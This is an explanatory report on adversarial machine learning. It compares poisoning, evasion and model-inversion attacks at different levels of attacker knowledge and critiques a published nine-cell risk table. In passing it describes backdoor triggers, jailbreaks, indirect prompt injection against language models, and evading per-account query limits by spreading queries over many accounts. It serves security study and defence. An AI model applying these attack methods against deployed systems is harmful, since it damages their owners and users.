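# Poisoning, model inversion and evasion attacks under white-, grey- and black-box attacker knowledge

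## The three attacks and the three levels of attacker knowledge

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Such systems include spam filters, malware detectors and chatbots, and they can be attacked in three ways. Poisoning corrupts the examples from which a system learns. Evasion alters the inputs to a trained system. Inversion, in one broad use of the word, recovers private data or the model itself from the system's behaviour.

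*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes could get a spam email past a simple filter while keeping it readable. The field drew wide attention a decade later, when researchers discovered that deep neural networks misclassify images altered too slightly for a person to notice.

What an attacker can achieve depends much on what they know, and papers sort this knowledge into white-box (everything), grey-box (something) and black-box (almost nothing). *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) judges the risk of poisoning, model inversion and evasion attacks at each of these three levels, which gives nine combinations. Other authors use the same terms for different things, so the paper's definitions need some care.

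### Training, loss and gradient

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" and "not spam". Its developer starts with training data, which consists of inputs paired with correct answers, called labels. The developer also chooses the features, the measurable properties the program uses, such as how often each word occurs in an email or how bright each pixel is in a photograph. A learning algorithm then sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how much each feature counts towards the answer. After training, the developer deploys the model to classify unlabelled inputs.

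The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is. For models that predict a quantity, such as a house price, a common choice is the mean squared error. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, use it to study poisoning of linear regression, the fitting of a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to data:

MSE = (1/m) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

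Here m is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the prediction for example i and yᵢ is the true value. An error of 10 adds 100 to the sum and an error of 30 adds 900, so a single point far from the line strongly affects where the line falls. Classifiers usually use other formulas, which give a high loss when the model assigns high confidence to the wrong label. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest loss.

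The gradient guides that search by giving the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this many times. An attacker can hold the parameters fixed, use the same method to calculate how the loss changes as the input changes, and adjust the input to increase the loss.

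A toy spam filter adds 2 points for each "prize" in an email, subtracts 1.5 for each "meeting", and blocks any email that scores above 1. An email with one "prize" scores 2, so the filter blocks it. The gradient of the score with respect to the word counts is the pair of weights, 2 and −1.5. A spammer who can read the weights can see that adding one "meeting" lowers the score to 0.5, which gets the email through. A spammer who cannot read them has to build a similar filter and study that, or send test emails and see which ones arrive. For evasion, much of the difference between the knowledge levels is how well the attacker can estimate this gradient.

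### Where each attack enters

Evasion happens after deployment. Spammers have practised it for decades by misspelling the words that filters associate with spam and adding harmless ones. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting the message inside an attached image, where text filters could not read it. Raff and colleagues give the usual formal version, in which the attacker turns an input x into A(x), subject to ‖A(x) − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, and succeeds if f(A(x)) ≠ y. The altered input must stay within a distance ε of the original, where p specifies how distance is measured, and the model f must no longer return the desired answer y. The distance limit suits photographs, where the attacker wants a change that nobody sees, but it suits other inputs less well. A spam email can change a great deal as long as the recipient can still read it, and a malicious program can change in any way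 that leaves it working.

Poisoning happens during training. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift what Google's Gmail filter counted as spam, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Gmail continuously updated the filter, so the attackers' emails could become training data. Some poisoning aims to make a model bad at everything, which amounts to a denial of service, and some aims to change its answers to a few chosen inputs. A backdoor leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker picked, such as a square of white pixels in an image. The attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later present it to the deployed model. Vassilev and colleagues also recognise "model poisoning",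 in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters rather than the data.

Of the three terms, "model inversion" has the least settled meaning. In its narrow sense, it means reconstructing training data, or features of it, from a trained model. For example, someone with access to a face-recognition system might recover a picture resembling one of the people it can identify. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the classic inversion attacks produce a representative of a class, which is similar to the training images but not a copy of any of them.

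Raff and colleagues use "inversion" broadly, for any attack that obtains information about a model or its training data. This includes membership inference, which establishes whether a particular record was in the training data. That information alone can do harm. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis. The term also covers model stealing, which NIST's taxonomy calls model extraction. For example, a firm might buy access to a competitor's credit-scoring service, submit thousands of made-up applicants and train its own model on the scores it receives.

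From here on, this report uses "inversion" in the broad sense and calls reconstruction, membership inference and model stealing by their own names, because a result about one often doesn't apply to another. For example, differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals, protects against reconstruction and membership inference. It gives no guarantee against model stealing, because it protects the training data rather than the model.

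### White-, grey- and black-box

A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and its defences, and usually its training data. Researchers study this worst case to find out how far a system's performance could fall. A black-box attacker cannot see the system's internals and can at most send inputs and read the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. A grey-box attacker knows more than a black-box attacker but less than a white-box one.

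Biggio and Roli make this more exact. They write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and w the trained parameters. A hat over a letter marks a component that the attacker knows only in part and has to approximate. The levels then look like this:

- White-box: (D, X, f, w).
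- Grey-box with surrogate data: (D̂, X, f, ŵ). The attacker knows the features and the kind of model, collects data from a similar source, and trains a surrogate model to estimate the parameters.
- Grey-box with a surrogate learner: (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). The attacker does not know the kind of model either, and hopes that an attack computed on some other model will transfer to the target.
- Black-box: (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

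In the black-box case every letter has a hat, because the attacker has only an estimate of each component. Biggio and Roli object to the idea of an attacker with no knowledge. Anyone who attacks a classifier of animal photographs knows that its features are pixels and that its developer trained it on pictures of animals. An attacker has to know at least what kind of features the classifier uses. For example, if a malware detector classifies programs by what they do when they run, padding a malicious program with code that never executes will not change the verdict or give the attacker any useful information.

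### Competing definitions of grey-box

There is no agreed definition of what an attacker at the middle level, grey-box, knows. Raff and colleagues define the grey-box attacker as one who "knows some information, but not all details" and has limited ability to interact with the system. They do not specify which details the attacker knows.

Other authors do specify what the attacker knows, but they disagree. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) includes, among its limited-knowledge cases, an attacker who has the training data, perhaps because it is public, but does not know the learning algorithm. At least one review article defines grey-box only this way. In its comparison table, the attacker has the training data but not the architecture or the parameters. Wen and colleagues instead describe a grey-box attacker who has no access to the training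 data, only to a different dataset with the same distribution. They contradict themselves about the learning algorithm, stating in one paragraph that the attacker knows it and in the next that the attacker has no information about it. They add that an earlier paper "mislabelled" the same assumptions as black-box, and that many types of grey-box attack exist.

Papers also differ on where grey-box ends and black-box begins. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) uses "black-box" for an attacker who knows the features but not the training data or the type of classifier, and who trains a surrogate on similar data. Biggio and Roli count the same attacker as grey-box.

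| Source | Name for the attacker | Training data | Learning algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raff and colleagues | Grey-box | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* | Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wen and colleagues | Grey-box | Similar data only | Contradictory | Unknown |
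| Biggio and Roli, typical case | Grey-box | Similar data only | Known | Unknown |
| *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* | Black-box | Similar data only | Unknown | Unknown |

Success rates from two "grey-box" papers should not be grouped together if one gives the attacker the real training data and the other gives only a similar dataset. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed attacks on image classifiers and found that poorly defined attacker knowledge had made the attacks hard to compare. They propose splitting this knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training process and the defence, then ranking attackers within each category. For example, access to the model's confidence scores is strictly better than access to its labels, because an attacker can work out the labels from the scores but not the scores from the labels. A single scale from black-box to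 white-box hides the fact that some attackers can't be ranked against each other, such as one with the training data and one with the architecture, because each knows something the other doesn't.

Their survey also reports that information about the target model had a disproportionate effect on attack success, as most researchers had assumed. But attackers without it could make transferred attacks that were almost as potent by using information about the training data or the training process. That result covers only image classifiers.

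### Knowledge and capability

What an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker can change. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) defines capability as the attacker's control over training and test data, and lists it separately from knowledge. In the Gmail case, the spammers were black-box attackers because they did not need to see the filter's parameters, yet they could try to write to its training data by sending email. Conversely, anyone can download and study all the parameters of an open-weight model and still have no way to alter the copy that a company runs on its own servers.

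Vassilev and colleagues list the capabilities in more detail. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, or the source code of the learning algorithm. The attacker may also have query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions. They also list a restriction called the "label limit", under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels.

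Query access is hard to class as either knowledge or capability. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a capability, whereas *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* counts the feedback from queries as part of knowledge. Raff and colleagues mix knowledge and capability throughout. Their black-box attacker knows neither the model nor the data, and can also alter data only before it reaches the system. Mixing the two does little harm for evasion, but it matters for poisoning because an attacker's chances depend first on whether they can alter the training data at all, which can't be determined from the white-, grey- or black-box label.

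### NIST's arrangement, and generative models

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The main division is by goal. An attack may break availability (the system stops being useful to others), integrity (it gives the answers the attacker wants) or privacy (it leaks data or details of the model). Evasion falls under integrity and inversion under privacy, while poisoning can serve either availability or integrity. A few attacks fit none of these three types, such as inputs designed to make a model use as much time and energy as possible. Vassilev and colleagues divide attacker knowledge into the usual three levels and describe grey-box as a range, in which the attacker may know the architecture without the parameters, or the parameters without the training data.

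The same document has a separate taxonomy for generative models, which produce text, images or other content. Vassilev and colleagues keep the three goals and add a fourth, misuse enablement, in which the attacker tries to get round the owner's restrictions on a model's output. A familiar example is a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a chatbot's refusals. The taxonomy also adds a capability called resource control, in which the attacker edits a web page or document that the model will later read on someone else's behalf. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text planted there can work as a command, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection both enter through the input to a deployed model, as evasion does, but the taxonomy does not list either as evasion.

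The same knowledge levels apply to generative models, but a single level may not describe the whole system, because different organisations often train the base model, adapt it and build the product around it. An attacker may have every parameter of an open-weight base model (white-box knowledge) but know nothing about the further training or hidden instructions that a company has added (black-box knowledge).

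In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, which is open for comment until 18 December. It focuses on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions as well as answering, and still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

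## The nine-cell risk table and the calculation behind it

Raff and colleagues wrote for companies that are deciding whether to pay for a robust model, one that resists attack. A robust model costs more in two ways. Training it can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. The finished model also usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because it ignores weak patterns that help with prediction but that an attacker can exploit. To weigh those costs against the losses that a robust model would prevent, they start from a common formula in risk management:

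Risk exposure = probability of an attack × cost of the attack

Raff and colleagues published their first version in June 2023. Their October 2025 version has the same formula and the same nine verdicts.

### The break-even point

The calculation uses six quantities:

- A is the accuracy of the ordinary model.
- p is the attack rate, the share of all predictions that are attacks.
- z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up, so its accuracy is A − z.
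- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- cₐ is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.
- D_R is the extra cost of training the robust model.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that every attack on the robust model fails. In their equations, the robust model treats an attacker's input like anyone else's, so it still gets some of these inputs wrong by accident. Leaving training costs aside, the average cost per prediction is:

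- Ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp
- Robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

In each line, the first term covers errors on ordinary inputs and the second covers losses to attackers. To find the break-even point, set the two lines equal and subtract cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) from both sides:

cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)z + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Gathering the terms that contain z gives the largest accuracy loss worth accepting:

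z = A p cₐ / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z = Ap. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of its predictions. The break-even loss is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, just under one percentage point, so a robust version has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Largely on this basis, they advise most companies against building robust models.

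The advice depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, which they themselves call unrealistic. If a bank's model approves a loan by mistake, the customer may return the money or a court may order them to. A fraudster will have moved it abroad or laundered it. The two costs could differ by orders of magnitude, and the same example then gives very different answers:

| Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error (cₐ/cₙ) | Break-even accuracy loss, 1% attacks | Lowest acceptable accuracy, 1% attacks | Break-even accuracy loss, 0.01% attacks |
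|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 points | 94.05% | 0.0095 points |
| 10 | 8.7 points | 86.3% | 0.095 points |
| 100 | 47.7 points | 47.3% | 0.94 points |

Suppose a company makes 10,000 predictions, 100 of them on attackers' inputs, and an ordinary error costs $1 while a successful attack costs $100. The ordinary model makes 495 ordinary errors and gets all 100 attackers' inputs wrong, which costs $10,495. A robust model with 85% accuracy makes 1,485 ordinary errors and gets 15 of the attackers' inputs wrong, which costs $2,985. If every error cost $1, the robust model would cost $1,500 and the ordinary model $595.

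At a ratio of 100, the formula implies that the company should accept a model that is right 47% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin if there are only two categories. A sensible company would instead drop the model or have people check its decisions, but the formula leaves out those options.

In the table's last column, attacks that are 100 times rarer and 100 times costlier give almost the same answer. When attacks are rare, the answer depends roughly on the attack rate multiplied by the cost ratio, and a company may not know either number. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand to set an upper limit on the attack rate, p. If a company checks 3,000 predictions and finds no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, provided its checkers can recognise an attack. But at a cost ratio of 100, an attack rate of 0.1% still justifies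 giving up 8.6 points of accuracy, so the check might not be enough to decide how much accuracy to give up.

### Adding the cost of training

The robust model also has to earn back its extra training cost. With equal error costs, it saves c(Ap − z) per prediction, where c is the cost of any error. It therefore breaks even when:

c = D_R / (Ap − z)

D_R has to be the extra cost per prediction, because everything else in the equation is per prediction. Suppose an ordinary model costs $10,000 to train and a robust one costs 100 times as much. The $990,000 difference, spread over 100 million predictions, adds about one cent to each. If A is 95%, p is 1% and z is half a percentage point, the robust model pays for itself once an error costs more than about $2.20. Over one million predictions, the threshold is $220. If z is larger than Ap, the robust model loses money however much an error costs.

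If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the company with 100 million predictions breaks even when an ordinary error costs about one cent and an attack costs about $1.05.

Both versions of the paper contain three slips that could confuse anyone checking the derivation. The simplified break-even equation lacks a z after cₙ, the equation with training costs has a minus sign where it needs a plus, and Ap − z is called the "numerator" when it is the denominator. These don't affect the results above, but a fourth error affects the advice. Raff and colleagues write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, and they count this against robust models because making an inaccurate model robust would lower its accuracy further. Their formula implies the opposite, because the break-even loss rises with A. At equal costs and a 1% attack rate, the break-even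 loss is 0.95 points for a model that is 95% accurate and 0.7 points for one that is 70% accurate.

### The nine verdicts

Raff and colleagues then estimate the quantities for each combination of attack and attacker knowledge:

| Attack | Knowledge | p | z | D_R | cₐ | p × cₐ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Black-box | ≈ 0 | Large | Large | Large | ≈ 0 | Unrealistic |
| Poisoning | Grey-box | ≈ 0 | Large | Large | Large | ≈ 0 | Unrealistic |
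| Poisoning | White-box | ≈ 0 | Large | Large | Large | ≈ 0 | Impractical |
| Inversion | Black-box | Low | Low | Low | High | > 0 | Solvable |
| Inversion | Grey-box | Low | Low | Low | High | > 0 | Solvable |
| Inversion | White-box | ≈ 0 | High | Infinite | High | ≈ 0 | Impractical |
| Evasion | Black-box | Low | Low | Large | Low to high | > 0 | Realistic |
| Evasion | Grey-box | Medium | Medium | Large | Low to high | > 0 | Realistic |
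| Evasion | White-box | ≈ 0 | Large | Large | Low to high | ≈ 0 | Impractical |

They define the verdicts as follows:

- Realistic: an attacker could reasonably expect to succeed, so a robust model would be an important defence.
- Solvable: the attack could happen, but existing techniques can greatly reduce the risk without a robust model.
- Unrealistic: the attack is unlikely unless the company is negligent.
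- Impractical: the attacker would need so much information that getting it would cost too much.

Raff and colleagues say they inferred the entries from the scenario and their own judgement, so the entries are not measurements. In the later version, they add that the ratings apply to the average company, and that an attack they call impractical may be a realistic concern for a particular organisation.

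They rate evasion as realistic because an attacker needs only to submit inputs and see the results. Inversion needs no more than that, but they consider differential privacy a good defence for training data and think someone who wants to steal a model would do better to build one. They argue that poisoning often fails in careful tests and that companies can guard against it. A company can check who labels its data, go back to a copy from before the attack, or attach a cryptographic signature to each example and its label so that any later change to either is obvious.

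The table has problems even if one accepts these judgements. All three poisoning cells have identical values, yet two are labelled "unrealistic" and one "impractical", so the verdict must depend on something outside the formula. The table also treats a near-zero probability multiplied by a large cost as roughly zero, which need not be true. If an attack affects one prediction in a million and costs $50 million each time, it adds $50 to the average cost of a prediction.

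The formula also suits evasion much better than the other attacks. Each evasion attack targets one prediction that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and p counts these predictions. A poisoner who tampers with the data once may corrupt any number of later predictions. A model thief may send thousands of queries and do harm even if the model answers all of them correctly, because the victim's loss comes from the copying. Neither p nor z describes those cases well.

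### Do white-box attackers have easier options?

The white-box column rests mainly on Raff and colleagues' argument that a white-box attacker probably has easier ways to do harm than attacking the model. They think the difficulty of white-box attacks probably also explains why observers have seen so few adversarial attacks in practice. On this view, attackers make the fewest attempts under the conditions where they are most likely to succeed. In the tests they cite, evasion always succeeded with full knowledge and succeeded at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge, yet their estimate of p for evasion falls from "medium" for grey-box attackers to almost zero for white-box ones.

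Their first example is an attacker who alters a medical scan so that a model reports cancer in a healthy patient or misses it in a sick one. They point out that changing the patient's record would have the same effect for much less effort. This is convincing if the attacker has broken into the hospital's computers, but knowing the model doesn't by itself let an attacker change files. A clinic that sends scans to an insurer to justify payment for treatment controls its own images and might know which model the insurer uses, but it can't edit the insurer's records. If the clinic is dishonest, altering the scan could be its easiest option.

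Their second example is malware. Criminals can hide a malicious program's contents from antivirus software with cheap, widely available tools called packers, so they have little reason to calculate an attack on a machine-learning detector. But using a packer requires no knowledge of the detector, so packers would make grey- and black-box evasion as pointless as white-box evasion, and Raff and colleagues rate grey- and black-box evasion as realistic. The example is a good reason to expect fewer attacks on malware detectors in general, but it doesn't explain the difference between the columns.

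Raff and colleagues also argue that white-box attacks usually follow a break-in, which would make a robust model a second line of defence. They recognise an exception for models that companies ship to customers, who can take the software apart, as security researchers did with the Cylance antivirus product. Open-weight models are another exception. In both cases the attacker gets white-box knowledge without a break-in, and so lacks the access to records and networks that would provide an easier way to attack.

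Raff and colleagues think some organisations should worry more about attacks on their models. Governments face hostile states that have the resources to try many methods at once, so those states may use a harder method even when an easier one exists. Banks offer rewards large enough to pay for expensive preparation. An attacker could use a company that supplies models to other businesses as a hidden way to reach all of its customers. Raff and colleagues contrast these organisations with hospitals, which criminals attack with ransomware because it takes less effort than an adversarial attack and pays better.

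These exceptions are reasonable, but they weaken the general argument. Governments and banks, like other organisations, have payrolls, staff and ordinary software that an attacker could target instead. An easier method therefore does not rule out an attack on the model unless it also leaves the attacker better off, given the potential gain and the risk of getting caught. Raff and colleagues also expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their ordinary security, so they recommend that companies include robustness in their long-term plans.

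### The attacker's expected payoff

The formula for risk exposure describes the victim's position. To predict whether someone will attack, it needs two changes.

One is to separate attempts from successes. Because Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on an ordinary model works, p stands for both. If only a share s of attacks succeed, the break-even accuracy loss becomes:

z = p cₐ(s − 1 + A) / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

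With a 1% attack rate and a cost ratio of 10, a success rate of 33% lowers the break-even loss from 8.7 points to 2.6. A low p in the table could mean that few people attempt attacks or that most attempts fail, and a company would respond differently to each. If most attempts fail, for example, a small improvement in the attackers' methods could greatly increase the company's losses.

The other change is to separate the victim's loss from the attacker's gain. The two may be similar in loan fraud, but someone who steals patient data might sell it for a few thousand dollars while the hospital pays millions in fines and legal costs. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages, which embarrassed the company but earned the users nothing. A high cₐ means that a company has a lot to lose, but attackers motivated by money will act only if they expect to profit.

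A simple version of the attacker's calculation is:

Expected payoff = sG − C − dF

Here s is the chance of success, G is the gain, C is the cost of the attempt, d is the chance of being caught and F is the cost of being caught. C includes what the attacker spends learning about the model. An attacker who cares only about money will go ahead if the expected payoff is positive and higher than that of any other crime they could commit.

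The same calculation can estimate how much knowledge of the model is worth to an attacker. Suppose a successful attack would bring in $10,000, and full knowledge of the model would raise the chance of success from 33% to 100%. That knowledge is worth up to $6,700 to someone who attacks once. Such an attacker would not pay $50,000 for a break-in to get the parameters, but would download them if they were free. Someone who could repeat the attack 100 times might pay for the break-in.

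The idea of a paying attacker is almost as old as the field. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter's owner each have their own costs and gains. The spammer tries to maximise:

Expected payoff = Σ P(x, y) × [U(C(x′), y) − W(x, x′)]

P(x, y) is how often an email x of type y occurs, where y is spam or not spam. The spammer changes x into x′, and the filter labels it C(x′). U is what that label is worth to the spammer, and W is what the spammer loses by making the changes. For each blocked email, the spammer looks for the changes with the smallest W that would get it through, and makes them only if W is less than the gain in U. A change can cause a loss even if it requires no spending, because an email without its sales pitch no longer sells anything.

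In one experiment, Dalvi and colleagues gave the spammer 20 points for each spam email that got through and deducted 1 for each added word. The filter's owner lost 1 point for each spam email the filter missed and 10 for each legitimate email it blocked. Before the attack, the filter missed 94 of 481 spam emails. After the spammer added words, it missed all 481. A second filter, which took the spammer's best strategy into account, missed only 93.

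These numbers fit poorly with two assumptions in the nine-cell table. Blocking a legitimate email counted as 10 times as bad as missing a spam email, and in other runs 100 or 1,000 times as bad. If blocked emails are the ordinary errors, a cost ratio of one tenth lowers the break-even accuracy loss in the earlier example to about 0.1 points. The second filter also lost no accuracy on legitimate email. It blocked none, while the original had blocked two, so resisting a white-box attacker did not require the "large" z in the table.

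Dalvi and colleagues' assumptions helped the second filter considerably, though. Each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer knew the original filter completely but did not expect it to adapt. When both sides could keep adapting, the contest never settled. The spammer added innocent-looking words until the filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate mail, then switched to other words, after which the filter began to treat the first set as innocent again.

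### The price of not knowing the model

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge, which they considered unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and learns the rest by sending test emails. The attacker also has an ideal email x*, the one with the best sales pitch, and every departure from it has a cost:

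a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. Removing the product's name, for example, would have a higher cost than removing most other words. The attacker wants the lowest-cost email that the filter will accept, and Lowd and Meek call its cost the minimal adversarial cost. An attacker with full knowledge of a simple filter can calculate a good answer directly. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to spend effort querying the filter and may still end up with a higher-cost email.

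They tested this on two kinds of spam filter trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the successful runs, the attacker found an email that cost no more than 17% above the minimum, and the worst result was 50% above it. The attacks needed a lot of queries, however:

| Words the attacker tried | Filter | Median queries | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 261,000 | 23 |
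| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 119,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 25,000 | 34 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 10,000 | 12 |

The table leaves out runs in which the attacker never found a useful starting point. These made up 16% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% of runs against the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could usually avoid this problem by starting from different emails. They also designed their method to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries, so the query counts are higher than a practical attacker would need.

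The results suggest that missing knowledge may hardly reduce an attacker's eventual success but greatly increase the cost of the attack. The increase depends on the price of a query. Sending 25,000 test emails costs $25 at a tenth of a cent each, but $25,000 if each one requires a new account that costs a dollar. Unlike someone planning a single fraud, a spammer can spread that cost over millions of messages.

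### Later attempts to put numbers on the risk

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) estimated attackers' profits in money. The researchers attacked models that detect fraudulent payments, assess home-loan applicants and identify automated Twitter accounts. Their attacker had black-box access but could see the model's confidence scores. They defined the profit from a successful attack as the gain minus the cost of changing the input, for example by using a different type of payment card.

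A successful attack on the fraud detectors earned about $10 to $125 on average, depending on the model. Nearly every attack on the most profitable target, a neural network, succeeded. For home loans, the average was $400,000 to $600,000. These figures overstate the expected payoff because they exclude failed attacks. Kireev and colleagues suggest that an attacker could subtract the expected cost of detection, but the basic calculation does not include it.

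Accounting for the attacker's costs can greatly change the estimated risk. With the higher of two spending limits, 85% of attacks on the Twitter models succeeded. When the attacker could spend no more than the attack would bring in, only 22% did. Reporting only the 85% figure would have greatly exaggerated the threat from profit-seeking attackers.

More knowledge did not always help the attacker either. Against the neural network, the black-box method succeeded more often and at lower cost than a gradient-based white-box method. Kireev and colleagues adapted the white-box method from one designed for other kinds of data, so a better white-box method might have achieved more. Gradients are also less useful when a feature, such as card type, can take only a few separate values.

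The same experiments give real values for the break-even formula. Kireev and colleagues built a version of each model that ignored every feature the attacker could change, which made it immune to the attacks they considered. For fraud detection, average accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%. By the formula that Raff and colleagues use, this loss is worth accepting if attacks make up more than 9.3% of predictions at equal costs, 1.0% at a cost ratio of 10, or 0.1% at a ratio of 100. These thresholds assume that every attack on the ordinary model works, so the true ones would be somewhat higher. For the Twitter models, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, and the equal-cost threshold is 0.26%. Ignoring some features needs no expensive training, so D_R for evasion can be smaller than the "large" given in the table.

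Other researchers have produced risk scores, mostly without estimating how often attacks occur. *RMF* (2024) combines the damage from a poisoning attack on an image classifier with the effort the attack takes. Its score describes the risk once someone carries out the attack. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) measures the effect of evasion on a lender's expected loss, which for each loan is the probability of default × the amount owed × the share of that amount lost in a default. It assumes a white-box attacker who can make small changes to a loan application, and describes this as realistic, whereas the nine-cell table lists white-box evasion as impractical.

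*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) is the closest thing to a replacement for the nine-cell table. It scores each attack on how feasible it is, how often it succeeds and how much harm it would do. The system's owner chooses a particular attacker, such as an employee or a customer, then answers a questionnaire about what that person could do and how serious the consequences would be. The success rates come from a dataset of published attacks on similar systems. This method avoids giving one rating for the average company and scores feasibility separately from success.

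Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six applications, including an email security system, and report that the results agreed closely with expert opinion. This is a weaker test than comparing the scores with real attacks. The experts may share the same mistaken beliefs about what attackers do, and success rates from academic experiments may not carry over to a system with other defences around the model.

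## What access attackers have had in practice

An attacker needs some way to reach a model, such as a public interface or a copy of the software. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who build AI systems which parts of those systems outsiders could reach (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023).

The researchers recruited respondents from April to July 2023 through Twitter, LinkedIn, personal contacts and Slack groups for machine-learning staff, and did not pay them. They excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. About three quarters of the respondents' companies were headquartered in Europe or North America, and just over half of the respondents had models in production. Each respondent answered for a single project. The 43 questions were mostly multiple choice and covered, among other things, whether third parties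 could access the project's training data, parameters, inputs and outputs.

Seventy people left part of the questionnaire blank, including 68 who skipped at least one of the four access questions. Grosse and colleagues calculated their percentages from all 271 respondents, so the blanks lower every figure. The last column below gives the shares recalculated for the 203 people who answered all four.

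| What third parties could reach | Share of all 271 | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 32.8% | 43.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% | 33.5% |
| Queries, but not outputs | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Everything except the parameters | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Everything | 1.8% | 2.5% |

White-box evasion was possible against 4.1% of the respondents' systems, or about 11 of them. The share rises to 34.6% when the attacker does not need the parameters. These figures support Raff and colleagues in treating white-box access as the exception, but they don't confirm their near-zero attack rate, because the survey measured opportunities for attack, not how many attackers take them.

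Training data was open to third parties in 6.6% of cases. Only 4.7% also let third parties submit inputs, which a backdoor attack requires. But at least 42% of respondents who kept their training data closed had taken some of it from public sources such as the internet, and 10% had taken more than three quarters of it from such sources. An attacker who can edit those sources may be able to poison the data without access to the company's copy.

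The respondents' answers cover only the access they knew about, and leave out employees and other insiders. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about six percentage points, but that calculation suits a random sample better than volunteers. They also found no significant link between a respondent's knowledge of AI security and how much access the system gave, so the level of access probably depends more on what each product is for than on decisions about security.

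### Query limits

Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries a third party could make over the whole time a model was available. They compared the answers with the number of queries that published attacks need:

| Queries | Respondents' limits | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | about 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
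| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% | – | – |

The other 19.1% did not answer. Most systems allowed either no queries, very few or an unlimited number, while most of the attacks need a number in between. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume too much access.

The mismatch is smaller than the table suggests, because a system with no query limit is open to every attack listed. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries, 24% allowed at least 1,000 and 17% allowed more than 100,000. An attacker whose method needs 100,000 queries instead of 100 therefore loses less than half of the possible targets. The figure in the "none" row may also be too high, because the published questionnaire has no option for zero, only one for fewer than 10, and a few queries are enough to submit an attack computed on a surrogate.

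An attacker can also get round a per-account limit by using many accounts. Three Chinese AI companies sent 16 million queries to Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 accounts, or fewer than 700 queries per account on average, according to MITRE (2026), the US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

### Routes to fuller knowledge

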